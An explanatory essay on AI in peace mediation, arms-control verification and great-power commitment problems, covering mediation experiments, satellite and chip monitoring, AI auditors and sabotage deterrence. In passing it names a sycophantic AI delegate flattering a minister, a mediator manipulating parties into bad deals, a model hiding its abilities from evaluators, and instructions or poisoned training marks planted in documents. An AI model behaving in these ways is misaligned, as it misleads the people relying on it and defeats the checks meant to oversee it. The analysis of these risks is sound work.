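Language models have made it possible to test mediators that work with ordinary language. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

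People in small groups, usually of five, wrote private opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winners. The members then criticised their favourite, and the system revised it.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the system's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals.

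In separate groups that used only the machine, opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight points. It did not grow when people only read one another's opinions. But groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically. In a later test with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, views on Brexit did not change.

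A newer experiment looked at an angry dispute instead of a policy discussion. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball shirt. The seller and customer had also left bad reviews of each other. Each pair had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

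Talks broke down in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI calmed the sellers, while the human mediators had no significant effect on the sellers' negative emotions. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. There was weaker evidence that it helped the parties find more valuable deals when their priorities differed.

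The customer in this experiment was always an AI, and the mediators could see what both parties had said they wanted. That removes much of the difficulty Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because a real mediator has to get this information from people who may gain by lying.

Agreement among British citizens is even weaker evidence about enemies at war. A person who endorses a statement about the voting age gives up no territory and doesn't have to worry that the other side will attack next year. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" in this research means statements that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. The experiments suggest that AI can find wording that people with different views will accept. This is useful to governments that already want a deal, but it doesn't give other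 governments a reason to seek one.

### AI in peace processes

The closest test so far took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes online discussions among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first met separately, partly to build trust, and then held a joint discussion in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

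Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. The organisers looked mainly for statements with high support in every group, so that a large group could not outvote a small one. A language model turned the most widely supported ideas into clear joint statements within hours, a job that can take negotiators months. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the results, and the participants then held a final vote without AI.

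Nine of the ten final statements had the support of at least 90% of every group, and the tenth, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, had at least 84%. The participants' top demand to world leaders was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Konya and colleagues warn that the method tends to favour vague statements, because these are easier to agree on than the details of a peace treaty. The participants had also volunteered to take part and had already worked for peace. Their agreement did not bind either side's leaders, and the project did not measure whether it affected the war.

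The United Nations has used the same discussion software since 2020. By early 2025 it had held more than 60 dialogues with it in places including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti, and had used them to support ceasefire negotiations in Libya. The software uses machine learning to estimate how people would vote on statements they have not seen, so a mediator can consult many more people than would fit in a room.

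OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026), a newsletter from the Open Knowledge Foundation, announced an online AI course in September 2026 for staff at bodies such as the UN and the African Union. Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser and one of the organisers, said resolving conflicts requires "superior human intelligence". Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* covers the launch of MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center to design AI tools for diplomacy and negotiation.

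A mediator could use a language model to explore how each party might react to a proposal, or to draft a clause in several languages. Peace talks are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens. There is no good public evidence that an AI tool has brought about a ceasefire, improved its terms or made it last longer. Such an effect would be hard to prove, since peace processes are few and nobody can repeat one without the AI.

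### Loyalty, neutrality and security

A government needs its AI delegate to pursue its real interests, but language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. A delegate might assure a minister that the other side is about to give in, when the minister would be better off accepting the current offer. Forethought considers this problem unsolved and suggests starting with negotiations where little is at stake. A government can also insist on approving every important concession, although this gives up some of the speed that made the delegate attractive. Even a delegate perfectly loyal to a leader may serve the country badly if the leader gains from the war.

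Neutrality is difficult even if nobody intends bias. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a model may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or other languages, and so favour people whose writing it interprets more accurately. The organisers of the Israeli–Palestinian discussions dealt with this partly by having native speakers compare versions of the system without knowing which was which. Rival governments could similarly test a mediator together before using it, but they might still suspect the company or country that built it of hiding a bias in it.

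The parties may also try to manipulate the mediator. They could exaggerate how much they care about an issue, or hide instructions to the AI in the documents they submit. The Habermas Machine limits exaggeration by using rankings, which show what each person prefers but not how strongly. But in peace talks, a mediator needs to know how strongly each side feels about each issue to find swaps like the one between the port and the river. A mediator whose developers reward it for reaching agreements may also learn to manipulate the parties into bad ones.

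Security may be the biggest obstacle, because a mediator that knows both sides' secrets is a target for spies. One remedy is to run it on special chips that hide its data even from the computer's owner and can prove which program is running. Both sides could then inspect the program instead of trusting whoever operates it. But they would have to trust the chips, and even if they knew which model was running, they would not know whether the model is fair. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations is not possible today, and expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses. Secure and confidential bargaining would also help people planning a cartel or a coup.

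AI mediation can prevent a war only if both sides want a deal but cannot find one, and trust the system enough to tell it things they would not tell each other. As of December 2026, AI can help people find and word an agreement, but it is not yet secure or trusted enough for enemies to share their most important secrets with it.

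## Checking that agreements are kept

A government that agrees to limit its weapons wants to know whether its rival is doing the same. Checking this is called verification. AI can already help people search satellite images and sensor data for signs of cheating. It might one day examine a state's secrets and report only whether the state is keeping the agreement. Governments may also need to verify agreements that limit AI itself.

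### Why checking makes deals possible

Suppose an arms race is worth 0 to each of two states, and a limit on missiles that both keep is worth 10 to each. A state that cheats undetected gets 15. If its rival catches it in time, the rival builds missiles too and both fall back to 0. When the chance of being caught in time is *d*, cheating is worth 15(1 − *d*) on average, which is less than 10 if *d* is above one third. With no verification, each state expects the other to cheat and neither has a reason to sign. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that new ways to verify missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible.

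But inspections also reveal secrets, so the access that reassures one state may show it where the other is vulnerable. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on their work.

In the example, suppose each yearly inspection adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection and reveals secrets worth 2 to the inspected state. Four inspections would deter cheating and reveal secrets worth 8, leaving each side a net gain of 2 from the agreement. If each inspection revealed secrets worth 3, no number of inspections would work. Four would reveal secrets worth 12, more than the agreement's value of 10, and three would give only a 30% chance of detection, which is too low to deter cheating.

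The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviets offered three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history.

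Soviet and American scientists had approved automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would have gathered evidence without inspectors. President Kennedy replied that the two or three stations offered were far too few, and his science adviser warned that Americans knew too little about Soviet earthquakes to do without inspections. The two sides also disagreed about what a US negotiator had offered in a conversation without an interpreter. The Soviets believed he had suggested two to four inspections, while he insisted he had said eight to ten.

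In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left underground testing legal. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, and Daley stresses that neither figure, three visits or seven, came from a technical expert.

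AI could ease the dilemma by making each inspection more informative. If it doubled the gain in detection from each inspection to 20 points, two inspections would be enough, and with a loss of 3 from each, both sides would be better off. But Daley warns that the same analysis can extract more secrets. Records of when a laboratory's chips are busy might reveal the pace of its research, and a rival can store the data until it has better tools. If AI also doubled the loss from each inspection to 6, the total loss from two would be 12 and the deal would fail again.

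One way to verify a treaty without exposing military secrets is to measure only what the treaty requires. The INF Treaty banned a Soviet missile, the SS-20, that looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, so they did not need to see the design of either missile.

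### Monitoring nuclear arsenals from space

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. That left no binding limits and no active negotiations for new ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but in September 2025 it offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond to it before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

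In February 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on a proposal to monitor the arsenals remotely with satellites and AI. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, had set it out three months earlier. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each side declares how many launchers, bombers and warheads it has deployed and where they are, and reports any changes.
2. Neither side interferes with the other's satellites.
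3. The inspecting side chooses a missile silo or a submarine in port and names a time. The other side opens the door or hatch as a satellite passes over, and may cover parts that the treaty does not concern.
4. Analysts compare the images with the declarations. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, show what has moved between passes, and AI helps to find, count and identify bombers.

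Remote monitoring already catches large changes. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended the New START treaty, US officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Over about two months in 2021, private analysts used satellite images to reveal hundreds of new missile silos in northern China.

Small violations are harder to see. In one commercial image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, Morić and Korda could not tell whether a submarine's tubes held missiles or just protective seals. Images from military satellites are about three times sharper. But a state could still display decoys among its warheads, so a count from space would give only an upper limit. Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be less likely to catch cheating than one with on-site inspections.

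A state could also publish evidence of its own restraint without waiting for a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this "demonstrative verification".

AI monitoring needs training data, and the inspected state is often the best source. To recognise a mobile missile launcher, a system needs many correctly labelled images of launchers in snow, in forests and under nets. The state that owns them could leave out a type it plans to hide. It could also put a small mark on every launcher in the examples, so that the system learns to look for the mark and misses launchers without it. Even an honest state might worry that an attacker could use the same system to find its launchers. The proposal would add a little training data, since each opened silo gives both sides an image whose contents they can discuss. Morić and Korda also suggest painting satellite-readable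 codes on bombers and launchers.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a system checks 1,000 images a week from sites where nothing is wrong and wrongly flags 1% of them. It would raise 520 false alarms a year, and if a treaty allowed seven inspections, they could resolve only seven of those alarms. The inspecting state could accuse its rival on weak evidence, which might wreck the agreement, or it could start to ignore the alarms. Making the system less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real violations. Analysts can filter out many false alarms with other evidence, but this takes time and reduces some of the benefit of automation.

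### Verifying limits on AI

The United States and China might agree to ban the training of AI models above a certain size, or just to warn each other before training one. Daley considers the weaker warning agreement, which would let both sides keep developing AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide inspection into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing. Most proposals focus on AI chips, which are physical objects, because software is easy to copy and hide.

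Counting chips is feasible partly because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data identifying the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, have distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can reliably spot. But a hundred H100s would fit in a shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

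How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals they compare would ban training runs above thresholds from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would reach the lowest threshold in three days and the highest in eight years. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the highest in less than ten months.

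Inspectors at a known data centre have to tell banned training runs from permitted work. Large training runs use a lot of power for long periods and move a lot of data between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can use these patterns to recognise training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who try to disguise their work, and no published study has measured how often power readings alone would raise false alarms.

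A stronger method is to repeat some of the training. The operator regularly records a digital fingerprint of the model during training. The inspector later picks some steps at random, re-runs them on a computer that both sides trust and checks that the results match the fingerprints. If the inspector re-runs 1% of the steps, an operator who falsified 300 of them has a 95% chance of being caught, but one who falsified ten has only about a 10% chance. The method also fails if the operator leaves a whole training run out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking.

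Governments might also want proof that a model has passed a safety test. An inspector would need to know that the tested model is the one in use, and that it is not hiding its abilities. Better hardware can help only with the first problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while researchers have no equivalent way to prove that an AI model is safe.

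| Task | Usable now | Needs more work, often years |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Visits to data centres, sales records, satellite searches for large sites | Secure location tracking, finding small or concealed sites |
| Checking training runs | Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, rough checks of power use | Secure network recorders, meters inside chips, proof of what a run involved |
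| Certifying evaluations | Confidential tests of commercial models | Hardware that can resist a great power, reliable tests of dangerous abilities |

Experts disagree about how soon the harder methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, even if developers learn to spread training across many small sites. They would add monitoring devices to data centres and build a shared data centre to check the results. Ansari is more cautious about methods that need new chips. He cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the chips harder to control.

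Koopmanschap and Barten think governments already have the technical means to control known data centres and track new chips. They see existing chips in hidden sites as the main weakness. Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about rules for AI-enabled weapons, which they expect to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

It is also unclear who should do the inspecting. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* States inspected each other under 95% of the arrangements in two-party treaties, while treaties with more members used international inspectors about half the time. The researchers favour a new international body for AI, with continuous remote monitoring and on-site visits when something looks wrong. Recruiting inspectors would be difficult, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors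 earn $80,000–130,000 a year while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 or more.

### An auditor that forgets what it has read

An inspector that could read everything but remember only the answer would remove much of the inspection dilemma. People cannot forget on demand, but a computer might be able to. An AI auditor could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a few questions, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit, and on the possible answers.
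2. Both examine the auditor and record its digital fingerprint.
3. The inspected state loads its records into a sealed computer, where the auditor reads them.
4. The computer releases only the agreed answers, with proof of which program produced them, and deletes everything else.

This relies on confidential computing, which uses the same data-hiding chips that could protect an AI mediator. A key built into the chip signs a statement of which program the chip ran. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks this method is ready for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by a great power.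 Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version of the technology.

The inspected state has to worry about leaks. Even yes-or-no answers can carry hidden messages, and twenty of them can identify one location out of about a million. The state could limit the number of questions, keep the computer off any network and destroy its storage afterwards while both sides watch. Harack suggests putting the computer in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

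An inspected state could falsify records or leave them out. If its computers made fingerprints of the data as they worked, the state cannot swap in different data later. But the inspecting state still has no way to know about undeclared computers.

An AI model is harder to trust as an auditor than a short program, which people can check line by line. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can fully predict how it will behave. Like an AI mediator, it could have a hidden bias or follow instructions hidden in the records, and checking its fingerprint would not expose either problem. Each side could bring its own auditor and compare the answers, but the inspected state would then have to let its rival's AI read its secrets. For now, simple programs are safer for questions with precise answers, such as how many operations a training run used. AI would be more useful for questions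 that require judgement, such as whether a laboratory's documents describe a banned project.

### Can a determined state still cheat?

Sceptics argue that a determined state will always find a way around the rules. It could hide chips, split a training run between companies or countries, or use better algorithms to get a forbidden result from a permitted amount of computing. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every such possibility as proof that verification is hopeless. Opponents of a nuclear test ban similarly argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they tended to assume it would be easy.

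Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the earlier example, if undetected cheating is worth *g*, the chance of detection must be above 1 − 10/*g*. If cheating raises a state's payoff from 10 to only 10.5, a 5% chance is enough. If it raises the payoff to 100, the chance must be above 90%. The United States and Russia each have about 1,700 deployed nuclear warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would change little, and a build-up big enough to matter would be much easier to detect.

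This reply is weaker for AI. If the first country to build a superintelligent system could dominate the others permanently, the gain from cheating would be enormous. The leader in the race might also see no reason to join an agreement. As algorithms improve, smaller hidden computing clusters could become dangerous. Inspectors would also be too late if they discovered a banned model after its developer had trained and copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick investigations and penalties that both sides agree on beforehand. Even then, inspectors can check only whether a state is keeping its promises now, and a rising power may break them once it is stronger.

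Governments have only begun to discuss much simpler measures. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for it and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but China did not immediately say whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends joint research on verification methods that both countries could trust.

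Verification can support peace only if it withstands deception, gives rivals evidence they trust, and does not expose their forces to attack. As of December 2026, satellites and AI can help catch large nuclear build-ups, but states cannot yet reliably verify compliance with strict limits on AI or trust an AI auditor with their most important secrets.

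## Keeping promises when power is shifting

Even with good inspections, a state that expects to fall far behind its rival may go to war while it still has a good chance of winning. AI could make this problem worse by shifting power quickly. It might also help governments make promises they cannot later break.

### How a shift in power causes war

Suppose a declining state and a rising state have to divide benefits worth 100 now and 300 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 later, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Both sides know all of this.

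Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 now. Later, the rising state could get 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 by fighting, so it will leave its rival no more than 40. Peace is therefore worth at most 140 to the declining state, less than the 190 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

Both sides would do better if they split everything equally, with 200 each. To get its 200, the declining state would need all of the present and 100 of the future. But later the rising state can get 260 by fighting and only 200 by keeping the deal, so it will break the deal. The declining state can foresee this. Better forecasts and more skilled mediators would not help, because neither side is mistaken.

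Limiting the shift in power would help. Suppose a verified agreement keeps the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.4. It can then expect at least 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 later, since it could get that much by fighting. A concession of 80 now makes peace worth 190 to it, the same as war, and a larger concession makes peace better. The rising state would keep 20 now and 190 later, for a total of 210, which is more than the 190 it would get from an immediate war. The agreement does not have to stop the shift completely, since with these numbers peace is possible as long as the declining state's later chance stays above about 0.27.

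### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any superpower would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to control it might quickly develop new weapons or find a way to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces. If AI systems could also design better AI systems, a lead of a few months might become too large for anyone to close.

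*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that this argument for racing is also a reason to expect war. If American leaders believe superintelligence would give them a decisive military advantage, Chinese leaders have the same reason to stop them from getting it. A state with a weak AI programme may be even more tempted to attack, because it has no hope of catching up.

Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect guide to an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If the strike succeeds with probability π, costs *I* to launch and brings destruction *D* when it fails, the prize must be worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With a 10% chance of success, a launch cost of 10 and destruction of 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 9,100, so a state facing those odds is safer waiting. In the paper's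 model of an AI race, waiting is dangerous for the follower because the leader dominates it if the leader succeeds, and the follower shares in the disaster if the leader loses control of its AI.

One good reason to doubt that a state would attack is that its leaders may not believe in superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research institute IAPS, influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. But this disbelief may not last. Rendall and colleagues note that AI already plays a crucial part in AI engineering, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and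 rapidly improving themselves.

Leaders who take superintelligence seriously may still be unsure whether it will leave them helpless. Suppose the declining state in the example thinks its later chance of winning might fall to 0.1 or might stay at 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, the rising state would leave it up to 160 later instead of 40. War is the better choice only if the declining state thinks the fall to 0.1 is more than 58% likely.

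Such uncertainty has several causes. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) notes that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal American models. An essay in Lawfare predicts that AI abilities will spread between countries even faster than past weapons did. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a gap of a few months could matter far more once AI does the research.

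The strongest reason for doubt is nuclear retaliation. In the example, attacking stops being worthwhile once each side's losses from war exceed 35, and a nuclear war would cause far greater losses. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They also report that Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

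But states will accept a more damaging war if they have more to lose by waiting. If the future in the example were worth 3,000 instead of 300, the declining state would attack unless war did more than 575 in damage to each side. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, since China claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

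Researchers disagree widely about the overall risk of a preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, at the low end. An attack seems unlikely while leaders are sceptical and the gap between countries is small, but stronger AI could change both.

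### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence. They identify two problems. A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions might also change if new leaders take over or the current ones become more ambitious.

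Their formal model shows why a gesture of goodwill is not enough, even if it requires a sacrifice. Suppose the United States would lose 10 from a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 200 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. If giving up 5 as a gesture prevents the war, both kinds of government will do it, so rivals can't use the gesture to tell them apart. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful, but it must exceed 200 to deter an aggressive government. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be that great a loss, especially for a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

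The United States could take some modest steps now. Developers could instruct their AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest accept that each step is weak, but a rival that is unsure whether it faces a threat may not need much reassurance. Some steps could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for instance, might lead rivals to think that such weapons are coming.

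They also describe three more speculative mechanisms:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as security. A large enough deposit might be politically impossible today, yet trivial to a country made rich by AI. The United States might also take the chips back by force.
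- It could build weapons that work only for defence, known as active shields. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Rivals would need to check that nobody could remove the lock and that the United States had few weapons without one. A lock that only has to know where the missile is would be much harder to fool than one that has to judge who attacked first.
- It could install a switch that cuts power to its military data centres if it strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar feature, because UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a false alarm could cripple the country's defences, and it might secretly build new systems without the switch.

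Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they are not sure that it should.

### Programs that can read each other

Software might let both sides bind themselves at the same time. In the earlier example of a missile limit, now without inspections, suppose a state loses 5 if it keeps the limit while its rival builds. The table shows each state's payoff, with A's first.

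| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **A builds** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each gets a payoff of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a RAND study finds that the race to build human-level AI could be one too.

Now suppose each state hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program before acting. A's program limits missiles if B's program is identical to it, and otherwise builds. If B submits the same program, both limit their missiles and get 10, but if B submits anything else, A builds and B gets at most 0. Neither side can gain by changing its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. It needs no court to enforce the agreement, and it works even if the two states never interact again.

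It does not guarantee cooperation, because if both programs always build, neither side gains by changing its own. Tennenholtz's rule is also fragile, because a single extra space would make the programs different and lead both states to build. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues designed more flexible programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will too, but nobody can prove much about what a modern AI model will do.

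Each state also has to know that the program it reads is the one that controls the missiles, and that its rival has no missiles elsewhere. Both requirements bring back the problems of verification. When power is shifting, the rising state must also be unable to replace its program after it has become much stronger. If it can, the program is no more reliable than an ordinary promise.

### Sharing the benefits

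A state might be less afraid of a rival's AI if it expected to benefit from it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that competing powers can find arrangements that benefit them all without giving up their core interests. For instance, a leading state could offer others cheap access to its AI or a share of the income from it.

But a larger prize does not make a promise to share it more believable. If AI raised the value of the future in the earlier example from 300 to 3,000, fighting now would be worth 0.5 × 3,100 − 10 = 1,540 to the declining state. Peace would be worth at most 410, because the rising state would still take nearly all of the future. The advantage of war over peace would grow from 50 to 1,130.

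This assumes that governments value each extra unit of wealth as much as the last. If they care much less about wealth once they have plenty, the rising state gives up little by sharing, and its rival has less reason to gamble on a war. Sharing does less to satisfy governments that mainly want power over each other. A promise to share would be more convincing if the sharing started early and took a form that the rising state could not easily take back, such as AI chips on its rival's territory. The chips could also help the rival keep up, which would make the shift in power smaller.

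### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an approach that does not require rivals to trust each other's promises. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let a rival dominate it. The argument has four premises:

1. A state that controlled superintelligence alone could dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
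2. Its rivals would rather risk a conflict than let this happen.
3. They could detect the project and disable it, by hacking if possible and by bombing if necessary.
4. A state that expected this would hold back.

Critics doubt all four. Wildeford and Delaney think a sudden, decisive lead may never appear, and that nuclear forces could remain a deterrent even if it did. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and that governments cannot risk their security by assuming the companies are wrong about what this will achieve.

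Rivals also might not dare to attack. Training an AI model is a normal activity today, so bombing a data centre to stop it would be an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger. They recommend starting with small acts of sabotage, which would give the other side time to back down. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile attacks would be the only option left. MAIM therefore depends on states not protecting their projects too well, which few governments would find easy to accept.

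Detection is difficult because AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that companies could approach this point in many small steps and then pass it too quickly for anyone to respond. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to gain the right to inspect each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but they cannot make a convincing threat about something they cannot yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years to react, and that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, and rivals still seem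 reluctant to test the limit.

Large data centres are easy to find and hard to put underground, but sabotage might only delay a project because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed equipment by attacking its control systems, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but AI progress only slowed. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay is still useful, because MAIM only needs to hold until states can set up a better verification system.

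Even a credible threat of sabotage might not make a state hold back. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that stopping a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would apply mainly to the most dangerous methods, leaving states free to benefit from safer ones. Suppose safer AI is worth 60 to a state, dominance is worth 200, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. The state will choose safer AI only if it thinks a bid for dominance is more than 70% likely to be sabotaged. Rivals would therefore need to be able to sabotage projects reliably and clearly distinguish the dangerous ones from the safer ones.

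MAIM is most convincing as a warning about what governments might do if frightened enough. Its more stable versions depend on inspections and shared limits that do not yet exist. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily, but this would also delay some of AI's benefits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would focus instead on making the United States more resilient, however AI develops.

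### How commitment helps extortion

A machine that cannot break a promise may also be unable to withdraw a threat. Suppose B holds an island worth 20 to both A and B, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. If A's leader threatens war over the island, B can ignore the threat, because A would lose far more than it gained. But suppose A hands the decision to a machine that will attack unless B gives up the island, and A cannot switch it off. If B believes this, it will give up the island.

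Extortion also works in the missile game. A could submit a program that builds missiles 60% of the time if B's program always limits its own, and 100% of the time otherwise. If B always limits its missiles, it averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, more than the 0 it would get by resisting, while A averages 13. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure on its own, and many of these outcomes are very unfair.

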